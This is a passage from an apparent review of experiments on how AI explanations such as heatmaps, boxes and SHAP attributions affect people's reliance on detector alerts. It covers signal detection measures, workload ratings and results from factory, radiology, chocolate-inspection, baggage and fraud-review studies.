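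RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature attributions, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

An average over all cases can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be interpreted as a better ability to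 tell right advice from wrong.

RSR also depends on how accurate the first judgements were. In the hotel review experiment, people working alone were right only about 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so many of their correct first judgements must have been lucky. Giving up a lucky guess lowers RSR as much as ignoring a correctly read pressure gauge, although the two are different failures.

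If the sample contains only alerts, all these measures deal with commission errors. To measure omission errors, researchers need real anomalies that the detector didn't flag, and a group working without the detector to show how many of those anomalies people find unaided. Skitka's simulated-flight study included both.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

An operator can accept more real alerts by getting better at recognising them or by accepting more alerts of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each alert gives the operator some amount of evidence that the anomaly is real. Real alerts usually give more evidence than false ones, but some false alerts give more than some real ones. The operator sets a threshold and accepts any alert whose evidence exceeds it.

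The distance between the average real alert and the average false one is the sensitivity, d′. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it in standard deviations, so at 0 the operator can't tell real alerts from false ones at all. The position of the line is the criterion, c. If H is the share of real alerts that the operator accepts and F the share of false alerts, then

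d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A c of 0 means the operator leans neither way, and a negative c means the operator leans towards acceptance.

Suppose that operators without explanations accept 90% of real alerts and 30% of false ones. Their d′ is 1.81 and their c is −0.38. Another group sees explanations and accepts 95% of real alerts and 50% of false ones. Their d′ is 1.64 and their c is −0.82. The second group catches more real anomalies, but it is slightly worse at telling real alerts from false ones and much more willing to accept any alert.

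The formulas also show how much each change contributes. If the second group had kept a d′ of 1.81 and only become more willing to accept alerts, it would have accepted about 44% of false alerts while catching 95% of real ones. So about 14 of the 20 extra percentage points of false alerts accepted come from greater willingness to accept, and about six from poorer discrimination.

For the analyst with 20 alerts, H rises from 8/14 to 11/14 and F from 2/6 to 5/6. Their d′ falls from 0.61 to −0.18, so by the end they can't tell real alerts from false ones any better than chance. Accuracy stays at 60% because the analyst accepts three more real alerts and three more false ones. Accepting all 20 without looking would raise it to 70%, because 14 of them are real.

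Numbers this small make d′ very imprecise, and if an operator accepts every real alert, z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) describes a standard correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases. Other measures, such as A′ and B″ in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), do not use the bell curves. The meaning of c also depends on which response a paper counts as "yes". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts rejecting a recommendation as "yes", so a negative c there means a readiness to reject.

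An operator can have a negative criterion (c) without automation bias, because an alert is evidence that a sensible operator should respond to. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best policy uses two criteria, a lenient one when the system has raised an alert and a strict one when it hasn't.

The plant with 10,000 readings a day shows how far apart these can be. If a missed fault and an unnecessary callout cost the same, the operator should act only when the other evidence is more likely under a fault than under normal running by a factor of

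normal cases / real faults.

For a reading picked at random, that is 9,980/20, or 499. For a flagged reading, it is about 100/19, or roughly 5. If missing a fault costs ten times as much as a needless callout, the factor drops to about 0.5, so the operator should send a crew even when the other evidence points mildly against a fault. Researchers have to show that an explanation pushed operators past the criterion that suits their costs, or that it lowered d′.

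### Asking for a first judgement

RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction all require a person's judgement from before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected one. Most operators see the alert first, because it is the reason they open the case. If judging first changes how people treat the advice, these experiments don't measure how operators treat it at work.

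Spillner and colleagues tested this with 298 people recruited online. They imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw data on 15 second-year students, such as grades, exams passed and tuition debt, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI system also gave a prediction for each student, which was wrong for four of the 15. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others answered first and could revise after seeing it. In each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

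People who judged before seeing the prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of following wrong predictions, compared with people who saw the prediction at once. This held with and without explanations. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, but their effect on rated trust depended on the order. With explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 among people who judged first and 3.09 among those who saw the prediction at once. Without explanations, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.20 and 3.25.

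The result was surprising because judging first is meant to make people think for themselves, and Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that the effect of the order is unclear. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the system's view.

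Every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, so the finding may partly reflect the particular students those predictions were about. Participants' answers had no consequences. The system was simulated, and the researchers picked its errors at random and produced its explanations from a simple set of rules, so the explanations couldn't have exposed a real weakness in a model.

Even so, asking for a first judgement may not be harmless. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow that people will use. If operators will see alerts immediately, a separate group working without the detector can show roughly what they would have decided alone. This comparison gives group averages, but it can't identify which individual decisions the detector changed.

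Trust ratings are a poor measure of such effects. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) compares a one-step workflow with one that splits a task into several steps, and finds no significant difference in scores on the Trust in Automation questionnaire.

### Control groups and placebo explanations

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need a control group that uses the same detector without the explanation. If they compare an explained detector with no detector, they can't separate the explanation's effect from the detector's. The hotel review experiment had the right control group, in which 100 people saw only the advice, while another 99 saw the advice with the words that influenced it highlighted. RAIR was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference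 well within chance.

The conditions also have to be alike in other ways, such as how tired or practiced the participants are. In the sonar study, participants worked without the aid while they were still alert and with it as they became tired. The study can show how people used the aid over a long day, but it can't cleanly separate the aid's effect from that of fatigue or practice.

If people accept more alerts with a bar chart than a control group does without explanations, they may have learned something from the bars or may just be impressed that there is a chart. A placebo explanation can separate these two effects. For the pump, the software could show two bars of random length or list facts unrelated to the alert. If the placebo raises acceptance as much as the real chart does, the chart's content isn't responsible for the increase. If d′ is higher with the real chart than with the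 placebo, operators are using information in the chart.

A placebo explanation has to look like a real one and be equally easy to read. A random explanation that is obviously absurd may make operators distrust the detector, and the real explanation will then look good only by comparison.

### Seeded errors, base rates and participants

Researchers need a detector to be wrong often enough to see how people respond, so they seed errors, which means choosing cases so that a set share of the advice is wrong. The model for the hotel reviews was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected cases so that half of its advice was wrong. In the student experiment, four of 15 predictions were wrong. People working alone were right about two thirds of the time, so each participant would have had only two or three chances to keep a correct judgement despite wrong advice.

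Using a real model's errors is better than inventing them, because a real detector tends to fail for a reason, such as a drifting thermometer, and its explanation may show traces of that reason. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI.

The share of wrong advice also affects the results. For example, the group without explanations accepts 90% of real alerts and 30% of false ones, while the group with explanations accepts 95% of real alerts and 50% of false ones.

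| Share of alerts that are real | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 16% (the plant) | 73% | 57% |

The explanations look helpful in the first experiment and harmful in the other two, even though behaviour is the same in all three. If a paper reports acceptance separately for real and false alerts, readers can redo this calculation for their own workplace. The result is only an estimate, because Manzey's participants treated alarms differently depending on how many were true.

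Smith and colleagues point out that real searches of the sea floor may turn up no threat at all, and that people tend to stop searching too early when targets are rare. An experiment in which half the cases are threats can't reproduce that.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people rather than operators, mostly from online platforms, and nearly half set a task unrelated to the participants' expertise. Using lay people makes large samples affordable, and the studies averaged about 309 people each. But lay people may depend on an explanation that an expert would barely read. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that experts rely less on explanations of single predictions because they can often decide from the raw data. Studies with trained staff, such as the sonar study of 36 people, are more realistic, but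 with so few participants they may detect only large effects.

### Rating workload

The standard rating of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it from low to high on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, searching and deciding it took
- physical demand: how much bodily effort it took
- temporal demand: how rushed they felt
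- performance: how well they think they did, with a poor performance counting as higher workload
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

In the original version, people also choose the more important scale in each of the 15 possible pairs. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a simple average.

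The total workload score can hide opposite changes in its component scales. An explanation might reduce mental demand by showing operators where to look, but raise temporal demand by giving them more to read. The performance scale causes a further problem in studies of over-reliance. Operators seldom learn straight away that they have accepted a false alert, so they may think they did well, which lowers the workload score. An explanation that makes operators feel more certain can therefore reduce rated workload even if their decisions get worse.

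People also rate the task from memory after it ends, so a calm hour with ten frantic minutes may get the same score as an hour of steady effort.

### Time and secondary tasks

Decision time is easy to record and shows how many alerts an operator can get through. By itself it is a poor measure of effort, because a long decision may reflect careful checking, confusion or a phone call, and reading an explanation takes time even when it saves work later. Comparing times for real and false alerts can help show whether operators check the evidence. An operator who does should often slow down when the evidence contradicts the detector, while one who spends about seven seconds on every alert is probably checking little of it.

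Some researchers add a secondary task, such as responding to a tone or doing arithmetic, and use performance on it to estimate how much attention the main task leaves free. The supply orders in Manzey's experiments worked this way. But people can choose to neglect either task, so a worse score on the second may reflect their priorities rather than a heavier workload. The extra task can also change the work it is meant to measure, as happened in Manzey's fourth experiment.

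The software operators use at work may already record data that can help measure their workload. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that security teams use data from their work platform to estimate each operator's workload and send cases for review to people who have the capacity to think about them. Collecting this data doesn't interrupt anyone, but it misses whatever happens away from the screen.

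### Gaze, pupil size and brain activity

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long. It is one of the more direct ways to detect a skipped check, because it can show whether an operator looked at the raw temperature plot before accepting an alert. It doesn't show what people take in. A study of chocolate inspection used eye tracking to see how highlights changed where inspectors looked.

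Pupils widen within seconds when mental effort rises, so pupil size can reveal ten minutes of high workload that a questionnaire would average out. But pupils respond much more strongly to light. A bright heatmap on a dark screen will shrink them however hard the inspector is thinking, so the screens with and without explanations have to be equally bright.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hopko and Mehta compare it with two methods that track blood flow in the brain. Functional MRI locates activity most precisely but requires people to lie in a scanner. Near-infrared spectroscopy is portable, like EEG, but slower to register changes. EEG tracks rapid changes while people work, and researchers have used it with air traffic controllers. However, it locates activity less precisely and reaches only the outer layer of the brain.

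All of these signals can change for reasons other than workload. Hopko and Mehta note that a faster heartbeat can mean physical effort or anxiety. Their review also covers 11 studies that looked for signs of trust in brain activity, and where those signs appeared in the brain varied widely between studies. Researchers usually interpret such signals by comparing them with a questionnaire, so some of the questionnaire's faults carry over.

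### When lower workload means less checking

Checking is a large part of an operator's work, so anything that makes operators check less will lower their effort ratings, shorten their decision times and probably reduce their pupil dilation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) describes this trade-off between effort and checking in industrial tasks. An earlier study by the same team found that a conversational assistant can take less effort to use than a dashboard but may make it harder to inspect the evidence behind an answer. The dashboard lets operators see how the data led to a decision.

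High workload does not guarantee that operators check the AI's recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded people tend either to accept whatever the AI recommends or to stop using it, and that explanations can add to the load. So an explanation that increases workload may also increase over-reliance, if it leaves operators too tired or rushed to check further. Nobody yet knows why some overloaded people accept the recommendations and others stop using the AI.

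For these reasons, a workload result is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate for false alerts. Operators who save time by skipping checks may shift work to other people. Suppose an explanation cuts the time per alert in the plant from three minutes to one. With 119 alerts a day, the operator saves about four hours. If the operator also accepts 50% of false alerts instead of 30%, maintenance crews get 20 more needless callouts, which take 20 hours at an hour each.

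## Highlights on images in visual inspection

Visual inspection suits explanations well because the evidence an inspector needs is usually in the image itself. If a box marks one solder joint on a circuit board, the inspector can look at the joint and decide whether it is cracked. This check takes a second or two, so the box doesn't have to be persuasive. How much it helps depends on whether it is in the right place and whether looking there is enough to decide the case.

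### How a highlight changes a search

Psychologists have studied marks on images since at least the early 1990s, long before developers called them explanations. They distinguish an indirect cue, which tells people that an image contains a target, from a direct cue, which also shows where it is. An alert alone is an indirect cue, and adding a highlight makes it a direct one. According to the summary of this research by Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, people given only an indirect cue often search the whole image anyway, and they often contradict the system even when it is right.

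A highlight draws the eyes to one place and makes that place quick to check. It also shortens the search of the rest of the image, which saves time but causes errors when the highlight is wrong. People often miss a target outside the highlighted area, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Researchers have found it in surgeons using an endoscope, people searching luggage and people scanning terrain for military targets. In a 2004 study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient was free of cancer when the same image showed a tumour elsewhere.

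The marks that help most also tend to do the most harm when they are wrong. In a 1993 study of chest X-rays, people who saw a full circle around a suspected tumour were better at finding tumours inside it than people who saw a dashed circle or two bars, but worse at finding tumours outside it. Reliable marks and difficult images also tend to increase both the benefit of correct marks and the harm of wrong ones, because they give people more reason to depend on the marks. The benefit also varies with skill, and in another mammography study, marks helped the weaker readers but made the strongest ones worse.

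### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested highlights on people who inspect images for a living. In their first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component or one fitted the wrong way round. The workers had about ten seconds per board and a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

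Each worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the detector could be wrong. Of the 48 workers, 26 chosen at random also saw a heatmap, in which bright colours marked the areas that differed most from faultless boards. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All the radiologists saw a score, and 52 also saw a heatmap.

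| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

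Heatmaps raised people's balanced accuracy in both experiments. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items they caught and the share of sound items they passed, so no one can score well by passing everything. The differences in speed were small and could easily be due to chance.

The factory result is one of the best for any kind of explanation. Workers with only the score did worse than the detector would have done alone (95.6%), while 73% of those with heatmaps did better than it. The balanced accuracy and detection rate together imply that workers with only the score rejected about eight of the 172 faultless boards and missed about five of the 28 defective ones. Those with heatmaps rejected fewer than one faultless board on average and missed about two defective ones.

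Little of this improvement came from catching the detector's mistakes. The detector was wrong on only five boards, missing defects on two and flagging three that were faultless. Workers with only the score overruled about 4.3 of these five predictions, and workers with heatmaps about 4.8. The heatmaps prevented about ten errors per worker on boards where the detector was right, and about half an error where it was wrong. The rise in the share overruled, from 86.4% to 96.9%, is statistically significant, but five boards give little basis for predicting how workers would treat other wrong predictions.

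The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so their whole improvement came from healthy X-rays. They reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy images with only the score and in about 10 with the heatmap. They also overruled fewer of the detector's five wrong predictions. With heatmaps, they agreed with the detector more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because the detector was right on 45 of the 50 images.

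Heatmaps made the factory workers much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but mostly made the radiologists more willing to accept predictions of either kind. The averages in the table give a rough estimate of both effects in signal detection terms, if following a prediction counts as accepting it. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, rose from about 2.6 to 4.1 for the workers, but only from about 0.8 to 0.9 for the radiologists. The radiologists' criterion fell from about −0.20 to −0.45, which indicates a greater tendency to accept predictions whether or not they were right.

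### When the box marks the wrong place

A detector can correctly flag a faulty product but highlight a sound part of it. Müller and colleagues studied this problem separately from the detector's own errors by inventing its verdicts and placing the highlights by hand. In each of two experiments, 30 students inspected pictures of chocolate moulds with 81 bars each. Before each picture, they saw a message with the system's verdict, either faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to check the picture for a bar with a small defect.

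Everyone did one block of trials with this message alone and another in which a red box also marked the supposed fault. The verdict and the box were both right in 70% of trials. The remaining trials were split equally between missed faults, false alarms and misplaced boxes, in which the chocolate was faulty but the box surrounded an intact bar. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some easy to spot. The second had more trials and used only fractures, the hardest kind to spot.

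| Chocolate | Verdict | Box | Errors in experiment 1, without and with boxes | Errors in experiment 2, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 19.3%, 5.0% | 32.7%, 1.9% |
| Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar | 17.2%, 27.4% | 29.3%, 54.1% |
| Faulty | Okay | None | 23.3%, 25.9% | 43.1%, 50.9% |
| Intact | Faulty | On an intact bar | 7.9%, 8.1% | 9.5%, 6.7% |
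| Intact | Okay | None | 1.9%, 1.1% | 2.8%, 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. In the second experiment, a well-placed box almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one made participants miss more than half of the faults. Across all trials, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

An eye tracker showed that participants missed faults because they looked at them less often when a box was misplaced. In the first experiment, they looked at the fault in 75.5% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 85.8% of the matching trials without boxes. In the second, the figures were 53.6% and 74.9%. They also spent less time looking at the rest of the mould, 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6 in the second experiment. Response times did not reveal this shorter search. They barely changed, because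 participants spent part of the time they saved looking at the box.

After finding an intact bar in the box, some participants kept searching for a long time, a few hardly searched at all, and most were somewhere in between. The average therefore reflects many slightly shortened searches rather than a careless minority.

Participants made these errors by overruling the detector when it was right, so the errors don't fit the usual definition of over-reliance. Anyone who had obeyed the message would have got every misplaced-box trial right. Participants relied on the explanation instead, and took an intact bar inside the box as a sign that the alert was false. An inspector who makes this mistake dismisses a true alert while believing they have checked it properly.

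The same behaviour worked well for real false alarms. In the second experiment, boxes cut the time participants took to decide about a falsely flagged mould from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without increasing errors. But a false alarm and a misplaced box look identical at first, since both show a box around an intact bar. There were 15 trials of each kind, so half of the moulds with an intact bar in the box were faulty, but nobody had told the participants this.

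In practice, an intact area inside a box may be much stronger evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the plant with 19 true and 100 false alerts a day used cameras, and one in ten of the boxes for real faults was misplaced. An inspector would then see about 102 boxes around intact areas, about two of them on faulty products. An inspector who dismissed these alerts without looking outside the box would be right 98% of the time, but would miss about two of the 19 faults the detector had caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on the product.

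Highlights can also be correct but incomplete. In another chocolate study by Müller's group, some moulds contained several faults and the system highlighted only some of them. A few participants stopped looking for more once they saw a highlighted fault. This matters if someone is going to repair the product, but not if one fault is enough to scrap it.

### How many misplaced boxes are too many

The second chocolate experiment gives a rough estimate of how accurate boxes need to be. On faulty moulds that the detector had flagged, a well-placed box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. If m is the share of these boxes that are misplaced, the gains and losses balance when

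30.8 × (1 − m) = 24.8 × m,

which gives m = 30.8/55.6, or about 55%. Boxes reduce the total number of errors as long as fewer than about 55% of those on faulty items are misplaced. The figures from the first experiment give a similar answer, about 58%. In the second experiment itself, 15 of the 85 boxes on faulty moulds (18%) were misplaced, so participants were well within the range where boxes helped.

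This assumes that people behave the same way however often the boxes are wrong, which is unlikely. If half the boxes were misplaced, inspectors would probably notice and start searching the whole image again. They would then lose much of the benefit of the correct boxes, although the misplaced ones would also do less harm. If only one box in a hundred were misplaced, they might stop searching elsewhere and miss nearly every fault outside a box. Earlier research found this pattern, with reliable cues causing more wrong decisions on the rare occasions when they failed.

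For a plant with mostly accurate boxes, a more useful calculation assumes complete tunnelling, where inspectors miss every fault with a misplaced box. The loss per misplaced box would then rise from 24.8 to 70.7 percentage points, and the break-even share of misplaced boxes would fall to about 30%. Boxes would therefore still help overall if 5% or 10% were misplaced, provided the task was as hard as finding fractures in chocolate. If inspectors already found 98% of flagged faults without boxes, boxes could add at most two percentage points, and a few misplaced boxes could outweigh that gain.

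The total also gives every fault equal weight. By the second experiment's figures, boxes cut errors on flagged faulty moulds from about 32% to 11%, but misplaced boxes account for 86% of the remaining errors. Müller and colleagues chose the positions of the misplaced boxes at random. A real method might misplace its highlights mostly for one kind of fault, such as faint cracks beside a shiny edge. Inspectors would then repeatedly let that kind through even as their overall error rate improved.

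An accurate detector can still produce misplaced highlights, and different methods can produce very different highlights for the same verdict. Senoner and colleagues compared three methods on the X-rays that their detector had flagged. The Grad-CAM heatmaps, which the radiologists saw, had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from a second method and 0.63 with those from a third. Methods can agree without marking the lesion, so a plant would need to compare its highlights with faults that inspectors have located by hand.

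### Mistakes that look plausible

Any defect on a chocolate mould counts as a fault, so people can usually decide as soon as they look at the highlighted area. In an X-ray of a suitcase, that area may contain something that only looks like a weapon. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how much this resemblance matters in *Some cues are more equal than others*. In their study, 120 psychology students searched X-ray images of cabin baggage for guns and knives, while a simulated detector put a red frame around each suspected weapon. For half the students, the detector's false alarms marked objects that looked something like a weapon, such as part of a suitcase's roller mechanism that resembled a gun. For the other half, they marked objects that didn't, such as a plastic box.

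Students who saw plausible-looking false alarms were worse at telling bags with weapons from bags without (d′ of 2.14 vs. 2.57). They also agreed with the detector's "target" verdicts more often (79% vs. 70%). The real weapons were the same for both groups, so much of the extra agreement was probably with false alarms. Trust ratings didn't differ between the groups.

The experiment also varied how often the detector was right. Students whose detector was right 91% of the time had a d′ of 2.48, compared with 2.23 for those whose detector was right 72% of the time. This difference is smaller than the one between plausible and implausible false alarms. Improving a detector may therefore help less than expected if it removes the implausible errors and leaves the plausible ones. Everyone saw frames, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

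Chavaillaz and colleagues also told half the students that the detector could mistake harmless objects for similar-looking weapons. This warning didn't improve their d′, and it slowed their responses to bags that contained a weapon (1.59 seconds instead of 1.37).

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports another baggage experiment, which compared highlights with a different kind of explanation. The researchers recruited 280 people online to screen 39 bags each. The detector was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The three errors were either all false alarms or all missed objects, and the researchers chose bags in which the mistake was easy to see. Some participants saw a heatmap of the image area that the detector based its verdict on, some saw two similar objects from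 its training data, and some saw no explanation. Participants who were unsure could open the bag, which took ten seconds and revealed the correct answer.

When the detector made its three errors, participants who saw heatmaps agreed with it less often and made more accurate decisions than those who saw pictures of similar objects. This was probably because the similar objects always came from the category the detector had named. If it mistook a harmless object for a gun, the participant saw two pictures of real guns, which made the detector's answer look better supported but gave no evidence about the object in the bag. A heatmap at least directed participants to that object.

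However, among people who saw an explanation for every bag or for none, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the heatmap, similar-object and no-explanation groups. The study therefore suggests that heatmaps are safer than examples from a single category, but not that they make screeners more accurate than having no explanation.

Participants who had seen the detector miss objects rated it as less harmful and as having more integrity than those who had seen false alarms, even though a missed weapon is more serious than a false alarm. False alarms came with a picture as an explanation, while misses came with only a sentence stating that the detector had found nothing. The pictures may have made the false alarms more noticeable, so the ratings may have little to do with how serious participants thought the errors were.

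Highlights can also influence decisions that have no single right answer. In a later chocolate experiment, Müller, in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, asked participants whether to keep or discard bars that all had visible faults. Heatmaps had no effect on average because two opposite effects cancelled out. Participants who saw a heatmap discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer bars with small, conspicuous ones. Both shifts appeared only when participants relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original picture. A quality manager who looked only at the total number of rejects would therefore miss that the heatmaps had changed which bars were rejected.

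### Why factory and laboratory results differ

Most research on heatmaps has been less encouraging than the Siemens experiment. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, including heatmaps, outlines and boxes. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 30% found a harmful effect and 70% found no effect. The percentages overlap because many studies found more than one of these results. They include results of any size, so they don't measure the average effect size.

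Whether saliency maps helped depended largely on the task. They were often useful to people checking a model for flaws, because they made people more likely to notice that it relied on a misleading feature. Even then they sometimes failed, as in one study where people couldn't always tell from the maps whether a model was using the content of the picture or its caption. Saliency maps rarely helped people classify images, even medical specialists or experts looking for mines in sonar images. When they did, it was usually because the model was right. Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows where the model found something relevant, but not what it found or how to interpret it.

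This accounts for much of the difference between the factory workers and the radiologists. A worker can compare the area the heatmap highlights on a circuit board with the same area on a faultless board and see that a component is missing. A radiologist has more left to check after looking at the highlighted area on an X-ray, because they still have to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion or the edge of a rib, and they have no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison.

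Experience is a less convincing explanation. The factory workers had been in their jobs for nearly 14 years on average. But when Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task online with untrained people, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The radiologists were also highly experienced, but heatmaps didn't help them overrule wrong predictions.

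The factory and chocolate experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. In both, highlights reduced total errors, and participants could usually check a highlight by looking at the marked place. Müller and colleagues found a drawback because they deliberately misplaced some boxes and counted those trials separately. In the factory, the score and the heatmap came from the same comparison with pictures of faultless boards, so a high anomaly score with a highlight in entirely the wrong place was probably rare. If a few heatmaps misled the workers, an average over 200 boards would hardly show it.

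The chocolate experiments may also exaggerate the harm. The students had at most five seconds per mould, and in the second experiment they had no intact mould to compare it with. Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than on most production lines. But students who know they are in an experiment may search more patiently than an inspector near the end of a shift, which would make the harm look too small.

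None of these experiments tested a queue of mostly false alerts. The factory detector flagged 29 boards, 26 of them defective, and the X-ray detector flagged eight images, five of which showed a lesion. Participants also inspected every item the detector had not flagged. Many of the errors that heatmaps prevented were on normal items in this group, which an operator who sees only alerts would never open.

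The effect of heatmaps in such a queue could depend on the type of task. This can be roughly calculated for 19 true and 100 false alerts if operators followed right and wrong predictions as often as Senoner's participants did. At the factory workers' rates, heatmaps would cut wrong decisions from about 15 to about three. At the radiologists' rates, heatmaps would raise them from about 48 to about 53, because operators would accept seven more false alerts and dismiss only two fewer true ones. The real numbers would differ, but heatmaps could make radiologists' decisions worse in this queue even though they improved accuracy in both experiments.

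## Feature attributions shown to fraud and alert reviewers

A reviewer checking a flagged card payment gets a table of perhaps a hundred values, such as the delivery address, the age of the email account and the time since the last purchase. A feature attribution shows which few raised or lowered the fraud score most. The reviewer can look those up in seconds but still has to decide what they mean, since a new email address may belong to a thief or to someone who has just changed provider.

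Developers still build these attributions into alerts. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) includes in each alert the three largest contributions from SHAP, the usual software for estimating Shapley values. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money, and gives the ten largest contributions to a language model, which writes them up for the analyst. Experiments since 2019 have tested whether reviewers decide better with such attributions, and the later experiments fixed many of the flaws in the earlier ones.

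### Students sorting true alerts from false ones

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 people, mostly students. In the first, 102 undergraduates saw five facts about a person from census data and a model's confidence that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model had classified every case as a high earner, so the students were in effect separating true alerts from false ones. They judged ten alerts twice, first with the confidence score alone and then with SHAP bars as well.

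Participants were right 59% of the time without the attribution bars and 61% with them. Small experiments often miss real differences, so Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. It ruled out a change of more than five percentage points. In a separate set of alerts, mental effort averaged 4.74 on a nine-point scale without the bars and 4.81 with them, and an equivalence test again ruled out a meaningful difference.

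The design may have hidden some of the effect, because students who had just committed to an answer had little reason to change it. The second experiment avoided this by showing everything at once. Its 57 participants judged whether a model had correctly predicted pupils' mathematics results from 13 facts, and saw bars for half the pupils. Again the bars made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, but the estimate for accuracy was so imprecise that the bars could have halved the odds of a right answer or multiplied them by 2.6.

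In their written reasons, groups of students in the first experiment mostly cited the facts of the case, then the confidence score. They used the bars mainly to adjust their view of that score. They took sensible-looking bars as evidence that the prediction was right, and discounted the score when the bars looked odd, as when a capital gain lowered someone's predicted chance of a high income. The bars rarely changed their minds. Weerts and colleagues found this reliance on the score worrying, since such scores can mislead.

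In the second experiment, the bars drew attention to facts that people otherwise overlooked. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the bars mentioned the number of absences, compared with two of the 20 who did not see them. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which the bars made people ignore a fact they would otherwise have used. This is a better result than the one for misplaced boxes on chocolate moulds, although 13 facts are far easier to keep track of than a hundred.

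### Three features or seven

Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Sage Advice?*, asked how much of an attribution to show and in what form. They recruited 200 people online to sort 80 emails into spam and legitimate mail, using only facts such as whether an email contained a link or a spelling mistake. Everyone saw the model's verdict. Some emails came with no explanation, and others with a graph or table showing the importance of three or seven features. The model was right about 50% of the emails for some participants and about 88% for the others.

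Neither more information nor the choice of graph or table made people more accurate overall. The seven-feature table made them slower than no explanation did. People with the more accurate model did better and were also better at catching its false alarms, even though these were rare.

People were more likely to accept the model's mistake of passing spam as legitimate when they saw more features, especially if their model was usually right. This is some of the most direct evidence that attributions can increase over-reliance, but it rests on little data. In the 88% group, each person saw one missed spam email with each of the five displays.

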